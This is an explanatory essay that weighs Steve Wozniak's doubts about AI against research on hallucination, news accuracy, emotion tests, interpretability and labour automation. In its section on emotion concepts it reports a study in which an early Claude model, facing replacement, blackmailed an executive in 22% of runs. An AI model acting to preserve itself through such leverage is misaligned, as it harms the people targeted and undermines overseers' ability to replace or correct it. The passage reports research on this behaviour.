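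Overall reliability rose only slightly over the 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on GAIA. These results are for agents that carry out tasks, so they apply only indirectly to a chatbot answering one question. They also come from just two sets of tasks, and some of the apparent unreliability in such tests is due to mistakes in the tests themselves. Of the 50 original airline tasks, 24 contained errors, such as wrong answer keys. The agents' calibration looked much better on the other 26 tasks, because confident, correct answers were no longer marked wrong.

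Rabanser and colleagues argue that how reliable AI needs to be depends on what people use it for. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be a helpful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but it should not run unsupervised if it fails unpredictably on the rest. Wozniak's "every time" is the standard for unsupervised use, but he applied it to answers he was reading himself and could ignore if they were bad. Others share his concern about reliability. The researchers cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common worry about AI.

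### Why do models state things that are false?

Wozniak wanted AI to state only what it knows. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why models tend to guess instead. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

AI models give false answers partly because of the first stage of training, in which they learn to imitate text. A model could avoid every falsehood by always writing "I don't know", but it would then imitate its training text poorly. To imitate well, it has to produce plausible statements, and some false statements look just like true ones.

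The researchers make this precise by imagining a sorting test. Someone shows the model a mixture of valid and false statements, half of each, and it must tell them apart. If V is the number of valid answers to a question and E is the number of plausible wrong ones, they prove that

rate of false output ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration and is usually small after this stage of training. V/E, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, is also small for a question like someone's birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones must therefore produce many false ones.

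Models make few errors where the facts follow a pattern, as spelling mostly does. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn each one only by seeing it. Kalai and colleagues show that, for a model that has just finished this stage, the share of such facts it gets wrong should be at least about the share that appears exactly once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, it should get at least about 20% wrong. The reasoning goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. When many items in a sample have turned up only once, many others probably haven't turned up at all. Einstein's birthday appears in many places, so models seldom get it wrong.

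This result assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text does, and models can repeat them. An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and the computer scientist Santosh Vempala, did not refer to truth. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, it counts a model trained on Wikipedia as hallucinating if it produces any statement absent from Wikipedia. By that definition, a model that copied an error would not be hallucinating. Wozniak's standard is harder to meet because he wants statements to be true, not merely faithful to a source.

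Kalai and colleagues think hallucination is avoidable. A program with a list of questions and answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. They think chatbots still hallucinate because of the way developers test them. Of ten well-known tests they examined, nine gave a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Test scoring can encourage an AI model to guess, just as it can encourage a student in a school exam. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing a date correctly. On an ordinary test, a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing earns 0.2 points on average, so a model that developers tune to score well will guess. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, guessing earns 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points on average, and saying "I don't know" is better.

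The researchers propose that tests state a confidence level, t, below which a model should not answer, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a level of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Their article gives 2, which seems to be a slip.) The net score in AA-Omniscience corresponds to a level of 50%, because a wrong answer there loses as many points as a right one gains.

The choice of penalty can decide which model looks best. These are the scores that Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon would get with their late-2026 answers under three penalties:

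| Points lost for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 68 | about 59 |
| 1 | 50% | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 75% | about 2 | about 45 |

Fable might do better in the last row if its instructions included the penalty, because it could then decline to answer more often. But someone who shares Wozniak's view of honesty would choose Carbon, even though it answers fewer questions correctly.

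Carbon left more than a third of the questions without a full answer, which would also disappoint someone who wants something useful every time. In one interview, Wozniak asked for AI that both answers every time and says only what it knows. On hard questions a model cannot do both, so he would have to give up some of one to get more of the other.

Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, and they put much of the blame on tests that the whole field uses. But a developer can penalize wrong answers in its own training without waiting for the field to change. OpenAI's hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% between two models, which suggests that a company can reduce guessing considerably while most public tests still reward it.

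### What happened when journalists checked the news?

The largest study of chatbots' answers about the news is out of date, but it is still useful because professionals checked the answers in detail. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public media organizations assessed the answers that four chatbots (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity) gave to questions about the news. The organizations came from 18 countries and used 14 languages between them.

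The journalists checked whether each answer was accurate, was supported by its sources, gave enough context, and separated fact from opinion. The EBU and BBC report that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Poor sourcing was the most common, affecting 31% of answers. The German broadcaster DW, which took part, adds that 20% contained major factual errors.

The 45% figure that made the headlines covers more than false answers. An answer could be true in every sentence and still count because it credited a claim to the wrong broadcaster. The 20% figure is a better measure of Wozniak's concern about truth, and it is still high. At that rate, someone who asked five questions would have only a 33% chance of getting five answers without a major error.

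The results also varied by chatbot. Gemini had a significant sourcing problem in 72% of its answers, while the other three were each below 25%. If each chatbot supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 17%. In its press release, the EBU (2025) nevertheless calls the problem systemic and not tied to any one chatbot, which is fair for the problem as a whole but misleading for sourcing.

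The broadcasters had an interest in the outcome. Chatbots compete with them for readers and sometimes credit them with claims they never made, and the EBU was pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information and media. This may have made the journalists' judgments strict, but not necessarily wrong. The researchers acknowledged progress since an earlier BBC study but concluded that AI assistants were still not a reliable way to get the news. They published the results in October 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the frontier models of late 2026.

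### How much does checking help?

An unreliable source can produce reliable work if something catches its mistakes. If a check in the 100-step task catches nine out of ten errors in time to fix them, the failure rate of each step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of finishing without an error rises from 37% to 90%, with no improvement in the model.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three of them because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* The three withdrawn manuscripts are 0.4% of the total, but that isn't the error rate, because a mathematician needs much longer than a day to check a difficult proof.

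Many of the manuscripts did not depend on that kind of reading. About 45% of them, or roughly 325, came with proof code that a computer can check, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* by the Xena Project (2026), a group that promotes computer-checked mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or a model writes a proof so that a program can confirm that each step follows from the ones before. If a sign error breaks the argument, the program rejects the proof, however convincing the prose around it is. If the program accepts the proof, the reader only has to confirm that the statement in the code matches the one in the manuscript.

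The number of problems the model tried is just as important. Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, puts it at about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt for each. The 372 in the collection are about 9% of those, which is remarkable for hard mathematics but would be dismal by Wozniak's standard of success every time. Such a success rate is valuable only where someone can separate the good results from the bad, which computer-checked proofs make easy.

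Formal proofs, which a computer can check, are also becoming easier to produce. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, one of the longest and most famous proofs of the 20th century, in 30 hours.

No program can check an explanation of the difference between A and B in this way. For most questions people ask a chatbot, the closest thing to a proof checker is a source the reader can open, which is what Wozniak asked for at Lehigh University. The EBU's results support this idea but also show its limits. Sourcing was the most common problem the journalists found, so a reader would have to open the link and check whether the page supported the sentence. A link that nobody opens could even mislead readers further by making a false answer look well researched.

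### What can a few questions show?

Wozniak offered much less evidence than any of this. He said "I try a few tests," according to Rude Vulture's transcription of the Fox interview, but he did not tell either interviewer how many questions he had asked or how many answers had failed.

A few questions can mislead in both directions. Suppose he asked five. If the chatbot fails one time in ten, the chance of no failures is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%, and the chance of exactly one is 5 × 0.1 × 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or 33%. That leaves a chance of about 8% that two or more answers fail. One in every 12 people who tried five questions would therefore see it fail at least twice, and might well go away thinking that it was hopeless. The chances for other failure rates are:

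| How often the chatbot really fails | Chance of no failures in five questions | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 59% | 8% |
| 30% | 17% | 47% |
| 50% | 3% | 81% |

The table also shows that even five questions give some evidence. A chatbot that fails half the time is about ten times as likely to fail two or more of them as one that fails a tenth of the time. If Wozniak saw several failures in a handful of tries, that is a reason to think the chatbot often failed on questions like his.

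Wozniak's test is evidence mainly about questions like his, and he seems to have asked mostly contrastive ones. If the chatbot handled that kind badly, five questions would mostly have exposed the same fault repeatedly. They would be almost no evidence of how it handled requests for a recipe or a summary. He may also have remembered the failures better, since people tend to forget answers that were merely fine.

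However, a single bad answer is enough to prove that a product does not meet his standard of reliable content "every time", and he had at least one. He could not learn from a few tries how often the product fails. A product that fails once in a thousand questions and one that fails on half of them both miss his standard, but only the second deserves to be called a disappointment.

Enthusiasts need more test questions than critics do to support their claims. A chatbot that fails 45% of the time will still answer five questions in a row correctly about 5% of the time. To show with the usual 95% confidence that a chatbot fails less than once in 100 questions, a tester would need about 300 good answers in a row, because 0.99<sup>300</sup> is just under 5%. Hardly anyone who praises a chatbot after an afternoon's use has tested it on that many questions.

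### Was he using the wrong version?

People who work with AI often reply to complaints like Wozniak's that the person has not tried the best models. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later directed AI at Tesla, gave the best-known version of this reply less than three weeks after Wozniak's interviews, though he did not mention Wozniak. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, he described two groups of people talking past each other. One had tried the free version of ChatGPT, or its voice mode, and formed an opinion from its silly mistakes. The other used the newest models, such as GPT-5.4 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.6, for professional work in programming, mathematics and research, where he thought that year's progress had been enormous.

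The programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than the one paying customers used for typed questions. When asked, voice mode gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff, almost two years before Wozniak's interviews. Willison thought many people would not guess that the voice model was weaker, because it feels as if the AI a person can talk to should be the smartest one.

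Wozniak did not name a product, so he may have been in Karpathy's first group. If so, his tests show little about what AI could do in March 2026, and less about what it can do now. Anyone who concludes from them that AI itself cannot explain a difference is making the mistake Karpathy described.

But Wozniak said he was disappointed and not a fan, which is not a verdict on the technology's limits. A person can fairly say that about a product based on the version the company offers. Ordinary users get the free versions too, and the company decides which model answers spoken questions and whether to tell anyone how old it is.

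Karpathy's argument also partly supports Wozniak. Karpathy said that AI had improved most dramatically at technical work, partly because developers can automatically check whether a program runs and train a model on the result, and partly because businesses pay more for that work. It had improved less at ordinary requests for information, writing and advice. Wozniak's questions were of this ordinary kind, so a subscription might have helped him less than it would have helped a programmer. Dutta and colleagues' study of ambiguous questions also supports this, because GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the two models that so often guessed what the user meant, were of the generation that Karpathy's second group was using.

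The headline results of late 2026 may be just as far from what most users get. Artificial Analysis recorded its highest accuracy with Claude Fable 5.1 on its maximum setting, which gives the model the most time to work before answering. On the company's broader index, which includes long professional tasks, that setting cost an average of $7.63 per task, while GPT-6 Astra matched its score for $3.26. A question about A and B would cost far less, but a company has little reason to give free users its most expensive setting for anything.

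Wozniak could easily find out how much the version mattered by putting 20 of his questions to both a free chatbot and a frontier model and counting the failures. A product that fails one time in ten would fail more than five of the questions only about 1% of the time, and one that fails half the time would fail five or fewer only about 2% of the time. Twenty questions would almost certainly distinguish a product as good as the first from one as bad as the second, but they would not show whether either was reliable every time.

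## Must a machine understand the brain or live a human life to replace a person?

Wozniak gave CNN two arguments for doubting that AI can replace a human being, one about how little anyone understands the brain and one about what a machine has never lived through. Neither is based on a chatbot's answers, so asking it more questions would not settle his doubt. He made both arguments in a few sentences on live television, so explaining them in full requires filling in some steps.

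The argument from the brain goes like this:

1. To replace a human being, a machine would need emotions. It would have to care about things, want to help others and want to be a good person.
2. Nobody can build such a machine without understanding how the brain works.
3. Nobody understands the brain well enough yet.
4. Therefore AI is not close to replacing a human being.

In Gizmodo's transcription, Wozniak says that a person has to have lived a human life to "understand what humans are going through".

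1. People catch small nuances in how others speak because they have lived a human life.
2. AI has not lived one.
3. Therefore AI will miss those nuances.

Even if people learn to catch nuances by living, the second argument fails if a machine can learn to catch them some other way, and researchers can test whether one can. The first argument's reasoning is stronger, but its first two premises are both open to challenge.

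### Does building a mind require a theory of the brain?

Language models are good evidence against the second premise, at least where ability is concerned. Their developers borrowed the idea of a network of simple connected units from nerve cells, but built the models without a theory of how a brain reasons. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, and the developers often cannot explain how the finished model works.

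The most striking example came eight months after the interviews. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis "working with Claude", as Harrison Dupré reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026). The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from the usual estimate. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a proof-checking language.

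A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written programs had accepted it. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he ran his own checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors.

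According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge directed the search for a proof. It began in an easier setting and moved to one where he thought he might combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. The mathematician Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will remember this as the moment they realized that AI had overtaken them at perhaps the hardest kind of human thinking. A proof that a person steered can't by itself show that AI has overtaken people. But Claude's suggestion is hard to reconcile with the lesson Wozniak drew from his high school chess program, that a person has to find the better method.

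Even the mathematicians had a proof they could trust before they had a readable one. By November 22, Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove outright.

Wozniak could fairly reply that he was talking about emotion and care, and that a theorem about prime numbers has nothing to do with either. But over thousands of years, breeders made dogs gentler and more attached to people without knowing what a nerve cell was. Parents also produce a brain that feels and cares without studying neuroscience, as his joke about the nine months implies.

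These examples show that understanding does not have to come first, but they don't show that training a language model will produce feelings. Breeders started with wolves, which presumably had feelings already, and parents pass on a design that works. A language model starts as random numbers, and developers train it to write well. It might learn to do that without feeling anything.

Not understanding the brain may matter more for recognizing a machine that cares about people than for building one. A mathematician can confirm a proof without knowing how its author thought, because the proof contains everything needed to check it. But there is no agreed way to tell a machine that cares about people from one that only writes as if it does. Nobody knows for certain what a sign of feeling would be, so Wozniak's "no sign yet" is weaker evidence than it sounds, and it would also be hard to prove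 him wrong.

### Turing and Dreyfus

Alan Turing answered a version of the first argument in his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". He proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He then discussed likely objections, including one from the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had argued that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it had felt, and know that it had written it.

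Turing replied that, on this view, the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine. The same would be true of other people, since nobody can feel anyone else's thoughts. In practice, he wrote, we follow the "polite convention that everyone thinks". He imagined an examiner asking a machine why its sonnet compared someone to a summer's day rather than a spring day, and the machine replying that "spring day" wouldn't scan. He thought Jefferson would have to take a machine seriously if it could keep giving answers like that.

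Turing admitted that consciousness was mysterious, but he didn't think anyone had to solve the mystery before answering his question. This works as a reply to Wozniak if replacing a person means carrying on a conversation, but not if the replacement must be able to feel.

The polite convention is also easier to extend to people than to chatbots. A person who knows that they have feelings can infer that other people do too, because other people have the same kind of brain and the same kind of history. A chatbot has neither, and it learned to write from people who had feelings, so its writing would probably sound like theirs whether or not it had any.

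Turing also listed things that people said no machine would ever do, such as be kind, tell right from wrong, fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream. He thought they were generalizing from the thousands of machines they had seen, each designed for a very limited purpose. But he thought the strawberries mattered, because a machine that couldn't enjoy them would find it harder to form the kind of friendship that people have with one another. Wozniak said something similar about living a human life.

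The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus developed this point much further in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, where he argued that understanding depends on having a body and sharing a way of life. The AI programs of his day followed rules and facts that programmers had written. A rule such as "answer the question" needs a further rule for deciding what the question is, and that rule needs another. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they are already in a situation that matters to them, and their needs and habits make some things stand out. Even to understand what a chair is, a person draws on how a body bends and what it is like to be tired.

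Wozniak's complaint about the one key word describes the sort of failure Dreyfus predicted. But language models learn from examples which words tend to matter instead of working from written rules, so the regress does not apply to them in its original form. Dreyfus partly anticipated this in a 1992 edition, where he argued that a neural network would need human needs, emotions and a humanlike body to learn from its own experience as people do.

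Chatbots are a difficult case for that view because they hold conversations without a body. A defender of Dreyfus could answer that chatbots get their sense of what matters from the millions of people whose writing they were trained on. If so, they should do well with the parts of life that people write about and worse with the parts that people seldom put into words, and the evidence on emotion seems to roughly fit that pattern.

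### How well do models read emotions on paper?

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five emotional intelligence tests to ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each question describes a situation in writing and offers several answers. In one, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker must decide whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness.

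Every model took every test ten times in December 2024 and January 2025. The researchers compared the results with the human scores from the studies that originally validated the tests.

| Test | What it asks | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | What a person in a situation most likely feels | 78% | 60% |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test | Which two emotions a character feels | 85% | 67% |
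| Situational Test of Emotion Management | What an upset person should do | 78% | 52% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, regulation | What you would think if you were upset at work | 86% | 56% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, management | What you would do if someone else at work were upset | 75% | 45% |
| Average | | 81% | 56% |

All six models beat the human average on all five tests. But the gap may be smaller than it looks, because the human scores came mostly from students. In the second part of the study, 467 adults took the same tests, with two of the tests shortened, and averaged 62%.

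The two workplace tests also ask people what they themselves would think or do, whereas Schlegel and colleagues describe the models' task as choosing the correct answer. Someone who admits that he would blame his boss loses points for being honest. A model can pick the two calm answers without having a temper to control. On the regulation test, people scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing, but it would be odd to conclude that they hardly understand emotions.

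A high score also may not show understanding because experts and psychological theories determine which answers count as correct, and a model trained on textbooks and advice columns may simply know what such writing recommends. The questions for three of the tests are public, so the models may have seen them in training. But the models did best on the regulation test, whose questions are under copyright, which suggests that memory is not the whole explanation.

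ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of the five tests. On average, people found them as difficult as the originals, and they judged that 88% of the new situations did not strongly resemble any original. Some versions were poor. People scored 93% on one new test, compared with 69% on its original, and 47% on another, compared with 68% on its original. Still, a program that had only memorized answers could hardly have written usable new questions.

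Schlegel and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT-4 shows cognitive empathy, meaning that its answers are consistent with accurate reasoning about emotions. They do not claim that it has affective empathy, which is feeling with someone. The tests included the relevant facts, but the researchers warn that people in real conversations often leave things out and expect others to infer them.

### What do they miss in conversation?

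*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the nuances Wozniak had in mind. It examines implicatures, things a speaker implies without saying. Suppose Bo offers to help, and Aya replies that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks. Aya has implied that Bo could buy them. If Aya adds that Cai has probably done it by now, the implication disappears.

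The researchers collected 271 implied meanings and asked models whether each was true. The strongest models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, matched people on those from newspaper articles and those from remarks in which "some" implies "not all". But the models struggled to do better than chance on 50 exchanges from real conversations. In one, a speaker mentions living close to a golf course, which implies that the family plays there.

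Fifty items are too few for a precise score. A model that would get 60% right in the long run could easily score anywhere from 46% to 74% on a set that small. The weak performance is still notable because the people in the comparison also worked from written text, without tone of voice. This is probably the best evidence for Wozniak's second argument.

The models' successes were not entirely convincing either. They often chose the right answer even when the researchers hid the remark or its context. For example, the idea that not every place charges a certain tax is plausible whether or not anyone has hinted at it. A model can therefore answer such a question correctly without understanding what the speaker meant.

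Wozniak spoke of nuances in "the way you speak". Some models now process speech directly, but they often disregard the tone. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) reviews several studies in which models relied on the words when the voice conveyed something different. In one, four models followed the words even when the researchers told them to judge by tone alone. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026) cites a finding that models do reasonably well with tone alone but largely ignore it once they also have the words. This is a serious fault when the speaker is sarcastic, because the tone can contradict the words.

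Wozniak predicted failures of this kind, but researchers' proposed explanations have little to do with the machine's lack of a human life. Developers usually adapt these models from ones trained only on text, which may bias them toward words. In some designs, the part that processes sound also loses much of the vocal detail before the language model can use it. Developers might fix both problems without making the machine live a human life.

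Ignoring someone's tone isn't always a mistake, either. A traveler who asks for train times in an irritated voice still wants the train times. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) points out that when a model ignores a user's tone, studies of emotion recognition alone cannot show whether it missed the tone or detected it and kept to the task.

People also understand lives they have not lived. A young doctor who has never been widowed may notice that a widower in his eighties is hiding how lonely he is, partly because she has met other patients and read about loneliness. She has also been lonely herself, which a model presumably has not, so her understanding probably goes deeper than a model's. That is a reason to test a model's understanding carefully, but it doesn't prove that the model has no understanding.

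### Emotion concepts inside a model

All of these tests judge a model by its answers. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers work at Anthropic, which makes and sells the model. They chose 171 words for emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories about each. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions to get a characteristic pattern for each one.

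The patterns depended on what a message meant, not just on whether it contained emotional words. In one test, a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, and the researchers changed only the dose. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" pattern strengthened and the "calm" pattern weakened.

The patterns also changed what the model did. In an invented scenario, an early version of the model learned that a company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It used blackmail 22% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that strengthening the "desperate" pattern and suppressing the "calm" one raised this rate to 72%, while doing the opposite reduced it to zero.

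A model can evidently form a working concept of fear without having lived a human life. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary for general readers, explains why it might. An angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a model that has to predict both needs some grasp of anger. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, who gets inside a character's head to play the part.

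Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that the model feels anything. They found that the patterns mostly reflect the emotion most relevant to the text at that moment, which may be a fictional character's, rather than a lasting mood of Claude's own.

Goldenberg and Gross, psychologists at Harvard and Stanford, argue that the researchers found concepts of emotions, not emotions themselves. In their account, an emotion both interprets a situation and reorganizes how a creature deals with it. Fear, for instance, narrows attention and speeds up decisions. They accept that Claude does something like the interpreting but see no such reorganization.

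They also point out that human emotions show no consistent pattern in the brain, so Claude's consistent patterns look more like learned concepts. This objection is weaker, because averaging over 1,200 stories would produce a consistent pattern even if the activity varied widely between stories.

Goldenberg and Gross disagree with both Wozniak and Dreyfus about what a machine would need. They would say a language model had emotions if its emotion-like patterns produced lasting changes throughout its processing, much as a threat can change how a whole group of people pays attention and makes decisions. The model would not need a biological body or even conscious feeling. But they took this standard from research on human emotion, which suggests Wozniak was right that such knowledge matters, if only for judging what someone has built.

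### What would replacing a person require?

Recognizing an emotion, acting as though one cares and feeling something are different, and people often do one without the others. A con artist recognizes a victim's fear and exploits it. A nurse at the end of a night shift may feel nothing and still treat a frightened patient gently. A parent may feel deeply for a child and still misread the child's emotions.

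The first premise of Wozniak's brain argument is that a machine must have feelings before it can replace a human being. But Keilar had asked about replacing humans "in some regards", and what a machine needs to replace someone depends on that person's role.

| What the person does | Recognize emotion? | Act with care? | Feel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks a mathematical proof | No | No | No |
| Explains the difference between A and B | Sometimes | Hardly | No |
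| Handles customers' complaints | Yes | Yes | No |
| Provides therapy | Yes | Yes, over months | Disputed |
| Is someone's friend or parent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Wozniak tried to get AI to explain A and B. Doing that takes some sense of what the listener wants to know, since a person who sounds worried may want a different answer from one who is curious, but it doesn't require the speaker to feel anything. Similarly, few customers with a complaint would ask whether the clerk was truly sorry if they got a refund and a civil reply.

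It is less clear whether a machine could replace a therapist. If patients recover because they get good advice and feel heard, a machine that recognizes emotions and responds well might be enough. But some patients may need to believe that the therapist cares about them. In the experiments on empathic replies, telling people that an AI had written the reply made a clear difference when the reply expressed care. A machine that feels nothing could give such patients what they need only by letting them falsely believe that it cares. Wozniak values honesty highly, so he would presumably object.

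For a friend or a parent, his premise is true almost by definition. Someone who learned that a friend of twenty years had never felt anything for them would think they had lost the friendship, or never had it, even though the friend really had done every one of those kind things.

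## Is AI replacing people at work or making them dependent on it?

AI could put many people out of work even if Wozniak is right that it cannot replace a human being, because few jobs require the worker to feel anything. His "no sign yet" referred to a machine that cares about people, not to job losses.

Replacing a task is also different from replacing a job, though it can still lead to job losses. Suppose two bookkeepers at a small firm sort receipts, chase missing invoices and explain the accounts to the owner. If AI takes over the receipts, it has replaced only one of their tasks. But if the receipts took up half their time, the owner may decide that one bookkeeper is enough for the remaining work.

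### How much paid work can AI do?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests how much freelance work AI can do on its own, using 240 projects that professionals had already completed. The researchers bought most of them from experienced freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. The projects include floor plans, animated advertisements, product designs, video games and data analysis. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

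Each project has a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and the professional's finished version. An AI agent receives the brief and files and must complete the whole project. Trained evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass, with no partial credit.

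In October 2025 the best agent in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, Manus, passed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). *RLI* reports that about 46% of the failed projects were of poor quality, some of them childlike, and 36% were incomplete, with files missing or videos that stopped early. Some projects failed for more than one reason.

Scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the July 2026 results, and Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) reports the November scores from Anthropic's comparison of its own models with OpenAI's.

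| Date | Model or agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The best score doubled about every three months over this period. That pace can't last, because the score can double only once more without exceeding 100%.

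Some of the improvement came from giving the agents more resources. At first they could spend up to $30 on each project. By July, Fable 5 had a budget of $150, up to 24 hours, and a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second AI reviewed its work and sent it back for revision. An employer could provide the same resources, so the higher scores are real, but an agent that used its whole budget would cost nearly as much as a freelancer on a typical $200 project.

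Hinchcliffe warns that 41.3% is not the share of the world's jobs that AI will eliminate. The index omits physical work, work whose results take a long time to judge, and anything that requires dealing with a client, such as tutoring and customer service. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that the index's tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean that AI could do a whole profession. In these tasks, somebody had already worked out what the client wanted and written it down, which is the part Wozniak complains AI does badly.

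### From projects to whole jobs

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it sets for people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. That score includes credit for partly finished work, and a report that meets two-thirds of the requirements may not be fit to publish. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including those two, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

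These are jobs that people do mostly at a computer. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, points out that in most jobs, using a computer is only one task among many. He thought Fable 5.2 was almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but he excluded dealing with other people and the physical world from that judgment.

Another measure of progress is a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Length here means how long the task would take a skilled person, not the model. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best model's horizon on mainly software tasks was about an hour. By late 2026, leading agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

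Progress in software is a poor guide to progress in other work. In the July results of the Remote Labor Index, success rates did not fall as projects got longer. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would have taken a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a fast-moving game, which a skilled person can do quickly. Employers therefore cannot tell which jobs are safe from AI just by how long the work takes.

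Researchers also disagree about whether AI takes over work suddenly or gradually. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found gradual improvement across a broad range of tasks and little sign of sudden jumps in a few. The researchers collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, who judged how well AI performed on over 6,000 text-based job tasks. The rise from 15.8% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index in about four months looks more abrupt, but steady progress can produce such a jump if many projects go from just below the pass mark to just above it at about the same time.

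### What has happened to employment?

The American job market was weak in late 2026, but there was no mass unemployment. In December, HRD America reported that unemployment was 4.0% and hiring had stalled (*November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*). The reported loss of 6,000 jobs is effectively no change, because the government's estimate of the monthly change in jobs has a margin of error of more than 100,000.

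Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, also from December. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with roughly 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals nationwide in a typical month. Goldman saw AI hurting employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of technology. It also estimated that construction work tied to data centers was 319,000 jobs above trend. Those jobs add to national employment, but graphic designers who lose work can't easily move into them.

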